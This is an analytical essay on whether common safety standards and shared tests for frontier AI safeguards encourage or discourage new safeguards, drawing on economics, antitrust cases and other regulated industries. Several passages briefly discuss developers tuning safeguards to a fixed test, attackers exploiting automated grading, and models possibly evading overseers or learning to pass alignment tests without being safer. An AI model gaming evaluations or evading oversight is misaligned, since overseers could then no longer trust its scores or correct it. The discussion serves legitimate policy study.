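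Even a good outside review may do little to help other developers. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could speed up other AI developers. If companies redact reviews of safeguards in the same way, a rival adopting a new method will have to repeat much of the testing.

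*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes auditors as both assessing companies against standards and checking the companies' own safety claims. The second role is more useful to a developer with an unusual safeguard, because an auditor could check a claim that the model gives novices no more help than the filtered version did, even if no standard mentioned reduced training data. The audit would still require deep access to private information and auditors with the time to use it.

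### When a developer would switch

In a simple model, a developer switches to a new safeguard if the expected benefit, pB, is greater than the added cost, E + dR. B is the benefit to the developer if it can use the safeguard, and p is the chance that regulators, auditors or its own board accept it. E is the extra cost of testing, d is the number of days by which testing delays the release, and R is the cost of each day's delay.

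Suppose, using invented figures, that a new safeguard would save a developer $10 million if accepted and has a 70% chance of acceptance. The expected benefit is $7 million. Testing costs $2 million and delays the release by 20 days at $0.3 million a day, for a total of $8 million, so the developer keeps its old safeguard. If shared tests cut the cost of testing to $0.5 million and the delay to 10 days, the total falls to $3.5 million and the developer switches.

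| Case | Expected benefit, pB | Cost, E + dR | Does it switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer designs its own tests | $7m | $8m | No |
| Shared tests are available | $7m | $3.5m | Yes |
| The developer runs its own tests while the model is under review anyway, so d = 0 | $7m | $2m | Yes |
| Shared tests suit the new safeguard badly, and p falls to 0.3 | $3m | $3.5m | No |

Delay accounts for $6 million of the $8 million in the first case, so a developer that can start testing early may not need shared tests. Its planning matters as much as the rules. The last case shows that shared tests can make evaluation cheaper without helping the developer, because a good safeguard may fail them if they measure the wrong thing.

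The calculation assumes that a developer whose new safeguard is rejected can go back to the old one without further loss. It also counts only benefits to the developer. If the new safeguard makes the public much safer but saves the developer nothing, B may be close to zero, and cheaper testing will then have little effect on the developer's choice.

### Tuning to the test

A fixed test gives developers an incentive to raise their score without improving their safeguard, and they may do so without intending to cheat. Similarly, the most successful attackers in the 2025 programme mainly exploited weaknesses in the automated grading and seldom defeated the classifiers themselves. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues weighted two classifiers using the mix that scored best on the test data. This probably changed little, since equal weights worked almost as well, and the team then had people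 attack the final system afresh. But a company that skipped the fresh attacks would have reported a slightly inflated score.

Testing a new safeguard against old attacks can also overstate how well it works. Attacks designed around one filter's weaknesses may have little effect on a safeguard that works differently. Sharma and colleagues warned that their improved classifiers might look better than they were for this reason. A shared library of past attacks could therefore make an unfamiliar safeguard seem more effective than it is until attackers have had a chance to study it.

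The problem is worse for safeguards against loss of control, where a model might resist or evade the people overseeing it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try this. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to do well on the tests. A developer with a better safeguard would struggle to prove it with these scores, because a rival with a worse safeguard could match them.

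Testers can make tuning to the tests harder by keeping some questions secret, bringing in new attackers and changing the tests often. Demis Hassabis proposes changing them every quarter. *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that companies give their private tests to outside organisations, which would run them on many models and publish only the results. Developers could then compare models without seeing the questions. The organisations would still need to change the questions, because developers learn something from every score.

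Common tests still allow comparisons that separate tests cannot. The four systems in the 2026 study are comparable largely because the same team attacked them in much the same way, although it changed the questions and rewards between some rounds. Nobody could compare Anthropic's classifiers with another company's safeguard even this roughly if each company chose its own threat, questions and definition of success. A small developer with a better method would gain the most from a common test, because it lacks the reputation that would lead reviewers to trust its private results.

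### Certifying a process instead of a score

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, support shared testing but doubt that anyone can yet certify a frontier model from its results. Nguyen was chief AI officer at the US National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the country's main standards agency. They point out that models soon reach top scores on benchmarks, that evaluators often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and that models change after testing. They would certify companies' processes and continuous monitoring instead of "snapshots", and describe early findings as provisional.

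They also want AI companies to pay for shared testing equipment, and funders outside the industry to pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. This would lower the cost of trying a new safeguard without letting those companies write the definitions to suit their own methods. There would still be too few people who can do the testing, and Nguyen and colleagues regard talent as the scarcest resource.

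Their case against snapshots is strong when a certificate is supposed to show that a model is safe. But a developer replacing a safeguard often needs to show only that the new one protects at least as well as the old, which is easier. Testers can attack both in the same week with the same questions, and grading errors that affect both alike will partly cancel out. Testers don't need to know the absolute risk of a catastrophe, though the small number of serious failures still limits what they can conclude, as it did in Anthropic's study.

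Certifying processes could help a developer in that position, unless reviewers who had no results to judge relied on what other companies do. Monitoring would give reviewers firmer evidence. In December 2025, Anthropic began a trial of its new classifiers on a month of real traffic and learned how often they would have refused a request. A developer could run a new safeguard alongside its old filter in the same way. It would learn a lot about wrongful refusals and common attacks, but almost nothing about rare, skilled attackers, so it would still need to hire people to test the safeguard against them.

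## How a common standard changes the reward for a better safeguard

A developer can have a better safeguard, and good evidence for it, and still not adopt it because no other company uses it. Economists have studied this hesitation since the 1980s, mostly in industries where products have to work together, such as telephones and computers. In their models, companies can stay with an inferior technology that all of them would like to leave. But a common standard can also make a better safeguard more valuable, because rivals can no longer save money by having none.

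### Waiting for others to switch

In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked whether the benefits of using the same technology could trap an industry in an obsolete one. In their model, each company chooses whether to keep the old technology or switch to a new one. A company gains when others make the same choice, and it cannot switch back once it has moved.

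Suppose two developers, A and B, both rely on output filters, and each is considering reduced training data instead. The invented figures below show each developer's net benefit.

| | B keeps the old safeguard | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the old safeguard | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 2, B gets 1 |
| A switches | A gets 1, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Both developers would be better off if both switched, but one that switches alone falls from 3 to 1. Let q be the probability, in A's view, that B will switch. If A switches, it can expect 4q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 3q. If it keeps its filter, it can expect 2q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − q. Switching is better only if 1 + 3q is greater than 3 − q, so q must be above one half. B faces the same calculation. If each thinks the other will probably keep its filter, both keep their filters, which confirms their expectations.

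The table makes the trap look worse than it is because it assumes both developers decide at once. If A switches first and B can see that it has, B gets 4 by following and 2 by staying behind, so B follows. A can predict this, so it switches. Farrell and Saloner found that an industry doesn't get stuck when its companies all prefer the same standard and know that they do.

Developers can get stuck on a shared standard when they are unsure what the others want. B may have built its whole review process around filters and prefer to keep them whatever A does. If A thinks B will follow with probability r, switching is worth 4r + 1(1 − r) to A, compared with 3 if A stays with filters and B doesn't move first, so A expects to gain from switching only if r is above two thirds. Each developer may privately want the change but wait for the other to begin, which Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia.

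Companies can reduce the uncertainty by telling one another what they intend. In the model, this solves the problem when both want the change. When they disagree, sharing intentions can make inertia worse, because a company that dislikes the new technology can say so and deter a rival from switching, even though it would have followed if the rival had switched. Meetings of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could have either effect. Members might discover that they all favour a new safeguard, or one might learn early that the largest member objects to it.

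Farrell and Saloner (1986) found in *Installed Base and Compatibility* that when an industry can only change gradually, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the temporary costs of incompatibility. Similarly, the first developer to adopt a new safeguard bears the expense of designing tests, training evaluators and answering regulators' questions, while later adopters can reuse much of that work.

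They also described the opposite error, excess momentum, in which users of the old technology follow a change because they fear being stranded. Suppose each developer gets only 2.5 when both switch to reduced training data. A might still switch because it would save money, even though B would not. B then gets 2.5 by following and 2 by staying, so it follows and ends up below the 3 it started with. A leading developer could put smaller ones in B's position if evaluators reorganised their tests around its new method, so some reluctance to follow the leader is healthy.

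### Whether the model fits safeguards

These models depend on a network externality, which the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis define as the change in the benefit a person gets from a good when the number of other people using the same kind of good changes. For example, a telephone is worth more when more people have one. But safeguards don't need to be compatible across companies, and one developer's output filter doesn't work any better when another developer installs the same one.

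Any benefit developers get from using the same safeguard must therefore come from the institutions around them. Evaluators can spread the cost of a common test over several companies. Auditors and customers recognise a familiar measure, and a court may treat a customary one as evidence of reasonable care. Unlike the benefits of a telephone network, which depend on other people having telephones, these are benefits that institutions can choose to extend to a new safeguard. A regulator, for example, can accept a safeguard that only one company uses.

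In the table, that decision would raise what a lone switcher gets. Call this amount s. With the other figures unchanged, A switches if q is greater than (3 − s)/(5 − s), as long as s is below 3:

| What a lone switcher gets (s) | Probability that the other switches must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 |
| 2.5 | 1/5 |
| More than 3 | No minimum, because switching pays regardless |

An equivalence clause, such as the one for security measures in the EU's Code, raises s if the AI Office applies it generously. Tests that suit several kinds of safeguard would also raise s. The case for expecting inertia is therefore strongest where a standard comes with tests for only one method and the reviewer is wary of others. It is weak where a developer can get its own method accepted without waiting for anyone else.

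Anthropic developed a cheaper successor to its 2025 classifiers without waiting for its rivals. But it was only replacing one filter with another, so auditors would still recognise the safeguard. Its payoff from acting alone was probably close to 3 or higher from the start. We can therefore learn little from this example about a developer that wants to give up filtering.

Companies can also coordinate in several ways. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists independent adoption, negotiation in a consensus body, following a leader, and using converters or more than one system at once. The last is the most useful for a developer wary of switching, which can use reduced training data alongside its filter before deciding whether to turn the filter off.

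Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that network externalities create a new kind of problem that markets cannot handle. A company that owns a better technology has a reason to help early adopters with their costs, since it will profit if the technology is widely adopted. This argument works better for products than for safeguards. A developer that invents a safeguard could publish the tests and code, and even pay for a rival's first evaluation, but it would not recover that money from adopters unless it sold the safeguard. It would gain recognition and shared tests, which may or may not be worth the expense.

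### How a standard can raise the reward

So far the comparison has been between two developers that both have a safeguard, but without a standard, a developer may compete against one that has no safeguard. In a July 2026 statement, high-ranking employees of several leading AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The same pressure applies to any safeguard that costs money or turns customers away.

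Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year, and customers cannot tell whether a model has it. A developer that cares only about profit and expects no accident will leave it out. Its researchers have no commercial reason to invent a version that costs $12 million a year, because having no safeguard is cheaper. If a standard requires the protection, the cheaper version saves $8 million a year. If proving that it works costs $3 million, the developer still gains $5 million in the first year and $8 million each year after that.

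Whether the developer gets this reward depends on the standard's wording. If the standard requires the $20 million method and allows no substitute, inventing a cheaper one saves nothing until somebody changes the text. A fixed minimum also adds little reward for a safeguard that costs the same but protects better. The developer may have fewer accidents and a better reputation, but it already met the standard. To reward that kind of improvement, a standard would have to rise as methods improve, as the EU Code's "state of the art" requirement is meant to do for evaluations.

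Economists have argued over a similar claim about pollution for more than thirty years. The Porter hypothesis, named after the business scholar Michael Porter, holds that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovations that partly or more than fully offset the cost of complying. Porter and Claas van der Linde set it out at length in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995). They argued that managers have limited time and information, so they overlook waste until a rule makes them look for it. They wanted rules that let industry choose its methods, encouraged continuous improvement rather than any one technology, and made it clear to companies what to expect.

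Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied the same year in *Tightening Environmental Standards*. They asked why companies would need a regulator to tell them to pollute less if doing so saved them money. They accepted that regulation can cause innovation and that some companies find savings, but they expected most rules to have a net cost and thought governments should justify them by the benefits to the public. Compliance also takes researchers' time away from other work, which may have been more valuable.

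Economists have since separated the hypothesis into three versions. In the weak version, regulation prompts some innovation. In the narrow version, flexible rules do this better than rules that prescribe a method. In the strong version, the innovation gains firms more than the rule costs them. The critics' best arguments are against the strong version, but the case for a shared safety framework doesn't depend on it. A framework could be worth its cost even if every developer made less money, provided it reduced the danger enough. The narrow version matters most for alternative safeguards, and the $20 million example is a small case of it.

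Palmer and her colleagues' point about diverted researchers does apply here. A company that must satisfy a standard built around filters will assign its engineers to improve filters. Anthropic's classifiers became cheaper to run between 2025 and 2026, which is the kind of saving Porter would predict, although a wish to stop refusing legitimate customers could explain much of it. The saving also came from improving a familiar kind of safeguard, so a standard could produce plenty of innovation but little experimentation with other kinds.

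### Spreading knowledge without removing the reward

Standards also spread knowledge. Once engineers have written down how a safeguard works and how to test it, a small developer can install it without hiring the people who invented it. Whether this helps or hurts further invention depends on how fast it happens, according to a growth model in Acemoglu, Gancia and Zilibotti's *Competing Engines of Growth* (2010). The paper uses "standardization" to mean the costly process of adapting new goods, which at first need skilled workers to make them, so that unskilled workers can make them too.

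In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, standardisation makes existing goods cheaper and frees skilled workers to invent new ones. But it also brings competitors, and an inventor who expects them soon has less to gain from inventing. Growth in the model therefore rises with the rate of standardisation at first, then falls once standardisation becomes too fast.

Few people can build a new safeguard for a frontier model. If nobody turns their work into something that ordinary engineers can install and maintain, they will spend their time maintaining old filters, and small companies will go without the new safeguards. But if rivals can copy each new safeguard within a week, its inventor gets no lead over them.

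I̶t would be a mistake to lean too heavily on the second half of this comparison.

The inventor in the model profits by selling a new good, whereas a developer benefits from a better safeguard mostly through fewer accidents and lower running costs. The developer keeps these benefits when rivals copy the method, and may even want them to, since an accident at one company can bring regulation for all of them.

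### The American car makers and pollution control

Sharing can still do harm when it becomes an agreement not to compete. On 10 January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring to eliminate competition in the research, development, manufacture and installation of pollution controls for cars. The federal government had encouraged car makers to work together on the problem, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, but the department alleged that they had cooperated to impede progress.

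Its main example was the "blow-by" device, which feeds unburned gases from the crankcase back into the engine. General Motors had developed the device, which cost buyers $5 to $10. Every car maker fitted it, without paying royalties, starting with the 1963 models. The department alleged that they could have done so a year earlier but had agreed among themselves to wait. It also alleged that executives had lied when they called new exhaust controls "technologically impossible" for all 1966 models, and that the companies introduced the controls only because outside firms had developed similar devices.

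Fifteen states made more detailed allegations in State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). They said the companies had agreed to install pollution controls only on a uniform date, and at least three times had agreed to try to delay installation. They said some manufacturers had been willing to fit the blow-by device nationally for the 1962 models. The states also accused the companies of restricting publicity about their research and of jointly appraising outsiders' patents, on the understanding that if one company obtained a licence, the others would get equally good terms.

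If the allegations were true, the arrangement removed most of the reward for inventing a better device. A company that invented one could not install it before its competitors or advertise that it was ahead, and an outside inventor faced something close to a single buyer.

The car makers denied wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the allegations were true. A grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone. After eight months of negotiation, the two sides settled the civil suit without the companies admitting anything. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved the settlement in October 1969 in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), and the Supreme Court affirmed it in March 1970. The settlement prohibited the companies from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from conspiring to present a united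 front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

A later version, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), is more relevant to a standards body. It barred the companies from agreeing to delay pollution controls or to restrain one another's decisions about when to install them, but expressly allowed otherwise lawful joint research and development. If the companies agreed to restrict publicity about research, they had to send the Justice Department a copy of the agreement.

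Twenty-two states, along with local governments and individuals, also sued, asking the courts to make the companies refit old cars with pollution controls, among other remedies. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claims in 1976 because the harm they wanted to repair was "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense" (Environmental Law Reporter, *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, 1976). The plaintiffs had conceded earlier in the litigation that proof of any specific delay was not at issue (*In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*), so the courts never established how much cleaner cars would have been without the alleged agreement.

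### The German car makers and diesel exhaust

In the European case, the Commission decided on 8 July 2021 that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had broken competition law between June 2009 and October 2014. Their diesel cars removed harmful nitrogen oxides by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. EU law set a minimum standard for these emissions, and the companies had held regular technical meetings to develop systems that would meet it.

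At those meetings, the carmakers agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also exchanged sensitive information about how much fluid they expected their cars to use. A car that cleans its exhaust more thoroughly uses more fluid, so it needs either a larger tank or more frequent refills. By fixing both, the companies removed much of the incentive to clean beyond the legal minimum. The Commission's competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, said the companies had the technology to do better than the law required (DW, in *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021)).

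The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €372 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it received full immunity under the leniency programme. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains that the Commission reduced the fines by 20% because this was its first cartel decision based solely on limiting technical development, with no price-fixing or division of markets. The Commission treated this kind of agreement as unlawful in itself, so it did not need to show that the companies had carried it out. It also did not decide whether their cars had met the emission standard. Companies that meet a minimum safety rule can evidently still break the law by agreeing not to exceed it.

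### What makes a minimum standard different

A minimum standard sets a level that companies may not fall below. The diesel agreement limited how far companies would rise above that level, and the alleged American agreement fixed when any of them could improve. The European Commission's competition department drew much the same distinction in a letter to the companies in the diesel case, *Case AT.40178* (2021). The letter lists joint activities that the department saw no reason to investigate further. The last column of this table adds comparable steps that AI developers might take.

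| What the car makers did together | Why the department did not pursue it | A comparable step for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Set minimum quality requirements for parts | Each company could set stricter ones | A minimum score on a common test of safeguards |
| Focused joint development on liquid exhaust-cleaning systems | Each could develop and sell other technologies | Joint research on output filters, with members free to use other safeguards |
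| Standardised the opening for refilling AdBlue | It saved money and did not appear to make cleaning less effective | A common format for incident reports |
| Discussed how to supply AdBlue to drivers | They shared data on demand only in anonymous, aggregated form | Pooled, anonymous data on attacks |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | They could use it only to influence legislation, not to coordinate their conduct in the market | A joint response to a proposed AI law |

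The letter gives the department's views but is not a formal decision, and American courts do not have to follow it. Still, it is encouraging for shared frameworks, because companies may concentrate their joint work on one method as long as each remains free to pursue another. An equivalence clause puts that freedom in writing, so it helps with competition law as well as innovation.

American courts have also dealt with competitors who used a safety standard to keep out an alternative. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a private fire-safety association's meeting with new members who would vote against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that they were not immune from antitrust liability. A start-up could cite the case if competitors packed a standards body's meeting to vote down its safeguard. It would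 have a much weaker claim if the members had rejected the safeguard on honest technical grounds.

Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, which limits its use against the discouragement that critics of shared frameworks worry about. If five developers separately conclude that a regulator will favor a filter, all five may keep their filters without having agreed on anything. In practice, developers would then go no further than the standard, and competition authorities could do little about it.

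### The suit over the AI slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers. They argue that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this would reduce the value of their subscriptions. Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis each responded that they agreed. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement by the companies' employees.

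As Huamani reported, the plaintiffs object to competitors taking a "shortcut" by agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

Proving an agreement may be difficult. Public statements of support can be evidence of one, but companies that share a worry might say the same things without having promised each other anything. Amodei had also written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which suggests he thought at least some of those conversations had not happened yet.

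If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, its purpose may not make it legal. The American car makers allegedly delayed protection, whereas the AI companies' leaders wanted to delay more capable models so that protection could catch up. That difference is large morally but smaller legally. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would lead to unsafe work. An agreement among the main rivals about how fast to improve their products is more like the uniform installation dates of the 1960s than a minimum standard.

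A shared slowdown could also change the reward for a better safeguard. If each developer may release a model once it passes a common safety test, a company with a better safeguard can pass and start selling sooner. If the companies instead agreed on a pace, or agreed that none would release until all were ready, a better safeguard would give its developer no such lead. The common test is easier to defend as a minimum standard, and it leaves developers more reason to experiment. It could still draw a lawsuit if the companies designed it to be hard mainly for newcomers to pass.

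OpenAI and Anthropic differed slightly on the legal risk. Altman welcomed a federal framework but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to start work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, most of the antitrust experts who were asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

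Their position seems right for safeguards. A broad exemption for safety talks would protect companies that share attack data, but unless Congress worded it carefully, it could also protect companies that agree not to exceed a common minimum. Guidance can distinguish the two, as the Commission's letter did for the diesel companies. The 1982 American judgment similarly let the car makers carry out any agreement that they had submitted in writing and the Justice Department had approved. The planners of an AI standards body could likewise ask for an opinion on a draft standard before anyone adopts it.

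Waiting for guidance can also discourage developers from sharing what they learn. When the Justice Department sued in 1969, Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution. Chrysler had an obvious interest in saying so, but lawyers who are unsure what the law allows do tend to advise silence. A developer that has found a weakness in a common filter, or a better replacement for it, might therefore keep the discovery to itself.

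## What common safety standards did to innovation in other industries

Decades of common safety standards in other industries give some support to both sides. American headlamp rules kept a useful technology off the road for years after European drivers had it, though regulators had good reason to worry about glare. When the United States replaced its detailed rules for small aircraft with broader ones, designers gained freedom but at first often waited longer for approval. Surveys of companies suggest a milder effect, linking standards to more small improvements and fewer new kinds of product.

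### Surveys of companies

In *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets*, the economists Blind, Petersen and Riillo (2017) estimated how formal standards and government regulation affect innovation efficiency, which is roughly how much innovation a company gets for what it spends. They used the German part of the Community Innovation Survey, which asks companies across Europe about their new products and processes. They found that the effects depended on how uncertain the company's market was.

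| Market | Formal standards | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | Lower efficiency | Higher efficiency |
| High uncertainty | Higher efficiency | Lower efficiency |

Blind and colleagues attribute the reversal to gaps in what officials know and to established companies' capture of standard-setting. Roughly, officials in a fast-changing market know much less than companies about which technology will work, so a binding rule is likely to fit badly. In a settled market, established companies know which standard would suit them and inconvenience their rivals.

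Frontier AI surely belongs in the bottom row, where standards help. That is evidence against the idea that common standards stifle innovation. But the survey treated standards and regulation separately, and the EU's Code of Practice is partly both, because companies may refuse it but the law recognises it. The survey also measured the efficiency of innovation rather than its variety, so a company that cheaply improved the same output filter every year would score well without ever trying reduced training data.

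Foucart and Li come closer to measuring variety in *The Role of Technology Standards in Product Innovation*. They studied 1,143 British manufacturers between 2006 and 2012, and separated sales of products new to the market from sales of products new only to the company. Companies that had drawn on technical standards later earned a slightly larger share of their sales from products new only to themselves, and a smaller share from products new to the market. The link with the smaller share was statistically much stronger.

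Their explanation is that a standard works like insurance. In an invented example based on a simplified version of their model, a company earns 10 from a breakthrough, 6 from following the standard and 3 from carrying on as before. A probability x of a breakthrough requires an investment of 5x². Without a standard, a breakthrough is worth 7 more than failure, and the company does best by investing until x is 0.7. With the standard to fall back on, a breakthrough is worth only 4 more, so the company stops at 0.4. Its expected profit rises from 5.45 to 6.8, less the cost of using the standard, but breakthroughs become rarer. A developer with an accepted filter is in a similar position, because the filter reduces both the loss from a failed experiment and the gain from a successful one.

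The British result may not apply directly to safeguards. Foucart and Li studied standards that make products work together, not those that set a minimum quality. They knew whether companies considered standards an important source of information, but not whether the companies had adopted any. They also think part of the link comes from selection, because companies with little prospect of a breakthrough have the most use for a standard. In the uncorrected data, companies that relied on standards sold more of both kinds of new product. The negative link appears in a model that relates earlier use of standards to later sales and adjusts for research spending, size and other differences.

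The number of countries that share a standard may also matter. Blind and Münch (2024), in *The interplay between innovation, standards and regulation in a globalising economy*, compared 26 high-income countries between 1998 and 2018. A 10% larger stock of national standards was associated with about 4% fewer international patent applications, while international standards were associated with more patents and more research spending. If AI followed this pattern, separate European and American frameworks would harm innovation more than one international framework would. But patents are a poor measure of safeguards, which developers often publish freely or keep secret. Blind and Münch also suspect that companies take out some patents mainly to block rivals.

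None of these studies shows what the same companies would have done without a standard. *Standards and innovation* (Blind, 2022), a review for the International Organization for Standardization, acknowledges that this gap makes it hard to tell what happens when standards reduce the variety of technologies on offer, and suggests randomised trials. A later British review, *Standards and Innovation* (Abdul-Rahman and Ozusaglam, 2025), finds that most research covers mature industries, so there is little evidence for a field as young as frontier AI. Case studies can't show what would have happened without a standard either, but they can show where a delay came from.

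### Adaptive headlamps

An adaptive driving beam is a headlamp that keeps its high beam on and dims only the parts that would dazzle other drivers. Sensors detect the other vehicles, and software reshapes the beam as they move. Europe has permitted these lamps since 2006, according to SEMA's *NHTSA Issues Final Rule Allowing Adaptive Driving Beam Headlights* (2022), an article from a car-parts trade association. The United States did not permit them until February 2022.

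The US lighting standard was an obstacle to adaptive headlamps because it set minimum and maximum brightness at particular points for two beams, an upper and a lower. An adaptive beam mixes the two, so it could fail the test even if it lit the road well. The standard specified measurable results, but it still excluded a promising design because its measurements assumed an older one. A test of AI safeguards that counted refusals could likewise exclude a model that never learned the dangerous material.

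In 2013, Toyota petitioned the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to change the standard, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2024). The agency proposed a change in 2018 and adopted it in 2022, after Congress had ordered it to. That was sixteen years after Europe allowed the lamps. Volkswagen and BMW had meanwhile asked for temporary exemptions, arguing that the lamps were at least as safe as the standard required. NHTSA denied both requests on the day it published the new rule, so neither company could introduce the lamps early.

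NHTSA had reasons to be careful. If the sensors miss an oncoming car, the lamp shines a high beam into the eyes of a driver who never chose to take that risk. The final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2022), cites numerous public complaints about glare. The agency decided that the European road test was not objective enough for an American standard. It followed much of a test from SAE, an engineering society, but added real curves to see how the lamps would perform on ordinary roads.

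Nobody knows whether this extra care was worth the delay, or how many lives the delay saved or lost. NHTSA did not quantify the rule's benefits because it could not accurately estimate how many crashes the lamps might affect or how well they would work.

After the rule changed, carmakers, lighting suppliers and others filed twelve petitions to revise it, and NHTSA denied them all in December 2024. Toyota and a trade association had wanted the option of testing with real vehicles, because newer systems can recognise a car by more than its lights. The agency kept its test fixtures, which carry real headlamps and taillamps, because a system it had tried responded to them much as it did to a car, though Toyota had objected that this system was an older one.

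Other petitioners wanted more detail. Valeo, a lighting supplier, asked for a laboratory plan with eleven set-ups so manufacturers could be sure they had complied. The agency refused this too. It also declined to specify how to aim the fixture's headlamps, partly because manufacturers might then design for the test instead of the road. The industry wanted both more freedom and more certainty, as AI developers did when they commented on the EU's Code.

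### Medical devices cleared by similarity

Most medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews before sale go through the 510(k) process. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the existing one, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. A device without such a predecessor usually needs full approval, often with clinical trials, or must go through a separate route for new devices of low or moderate risk. The EU Code follows much the same principle in its lighter treatment of models that resemble a safe reference model.

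This gives makers a reason to stay close to existing devices. The size of the effect is harder to show, because most improvements in any industry are small. The economist Ariel Stern measured a related delay among riskier devices that need full approval. The first device of a new kind spent about 34%, or roughly seven months, longer in review than later ones. Technical novelty explained little of the difference, but approvals were faster once the FDA had published guidelines. Pioneers thus seem to lose time mainly because nobody has settled what evidence they should submit. If AI safeguards are similar, innovators could benefit more from reviewers publishing what evidence they expect than from a looser standard.

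Approving products based on their similarity to earlier ones can also let unsafe products through. In 2005 the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball and socket, based on its similarity to earlier hips. DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation. When each device only has to resemble an earlier one, small differences can add up over several generations. The EU's Code limits this drift by restricting which models can serve as a reference.

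The stricter route has kept out some harmful alternatives. Trilucent breast implants, filled with soybean oil, went on sale in Europe in the 1990s as an alternative to silicone. The FDA never approved them, and in 2000 the British authorities advised women to have them removed because the oil might break down into toxic substances. Their makers had presented them as an improvement, and if the FDA had accepted such claims without long-term evidence, American patients would have been exposed too. Requiring that evidence would also have delayed a safe new filler.

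### Cryptographic modules

US federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive data must use validated cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does the encrypting. Private laboratories test the modules against a standard called FIPS 140, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation programme with a Canadian agency. NIST treats data protected by an unvalidated module as unencrypted. Companies that sell these modules to the government must therefore meet the standard.

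A certificate covers specific versions of a module, so changing the code can mean validating it again. Minor changes get a shorter review, but changes that affect security can require new tests. Vendors have at times waited more than a year for a certificate. A vendor may then have to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a corrected one that its government customers can't yet use.

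In December 2013 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used free encryption library, disclosed a bug that stopped one of the random-number generators in their validated module from working. They did not plan to fix it, because under the validation standard, changing the module would have taken considerable money and effort. The bug did little harm because apparently nobody was using that generator. Experts already suspected that the generator's design, which NIST had approved, contained a deliberate weakness, and NIST withdrew its approval in 2014.

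Validation still catches many errors. In an early NIST tally of 164 modules, the laboratories found security flaws in almost half. Amateur encryption often looks sound to its inventor but fails when an expert attacks it, so limiting agencies to published, well-studied methods has probably kept out many more bad alternatives than good ones. NIST has introduced a faster review for changes that fix publicly known vulnerabilities.

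This case is the closest of the four to an AI safeguard that has to withstand attackers. If a certificate covered only one version of an output filter, a developer that discovered a new jailbreak might have to choose between keeping its certificate and fixing the filter that day. The problem would affect familiar filters as much as unusual safeguards, since both need frequent repairs.

### Small aircraft

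The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced its detailed design rules for small aircraft with rules that specify outcomes. Under the old rules, a company whose new technology did not fit them needed a special condition, an exemption or a finding of equivalent safety, all of which could take a long time. Studies that the FAA sponsored in 2009 and 2013 raised concerns that the old rules relied on outdated technology and slowed the certification of designs that could improve safety.

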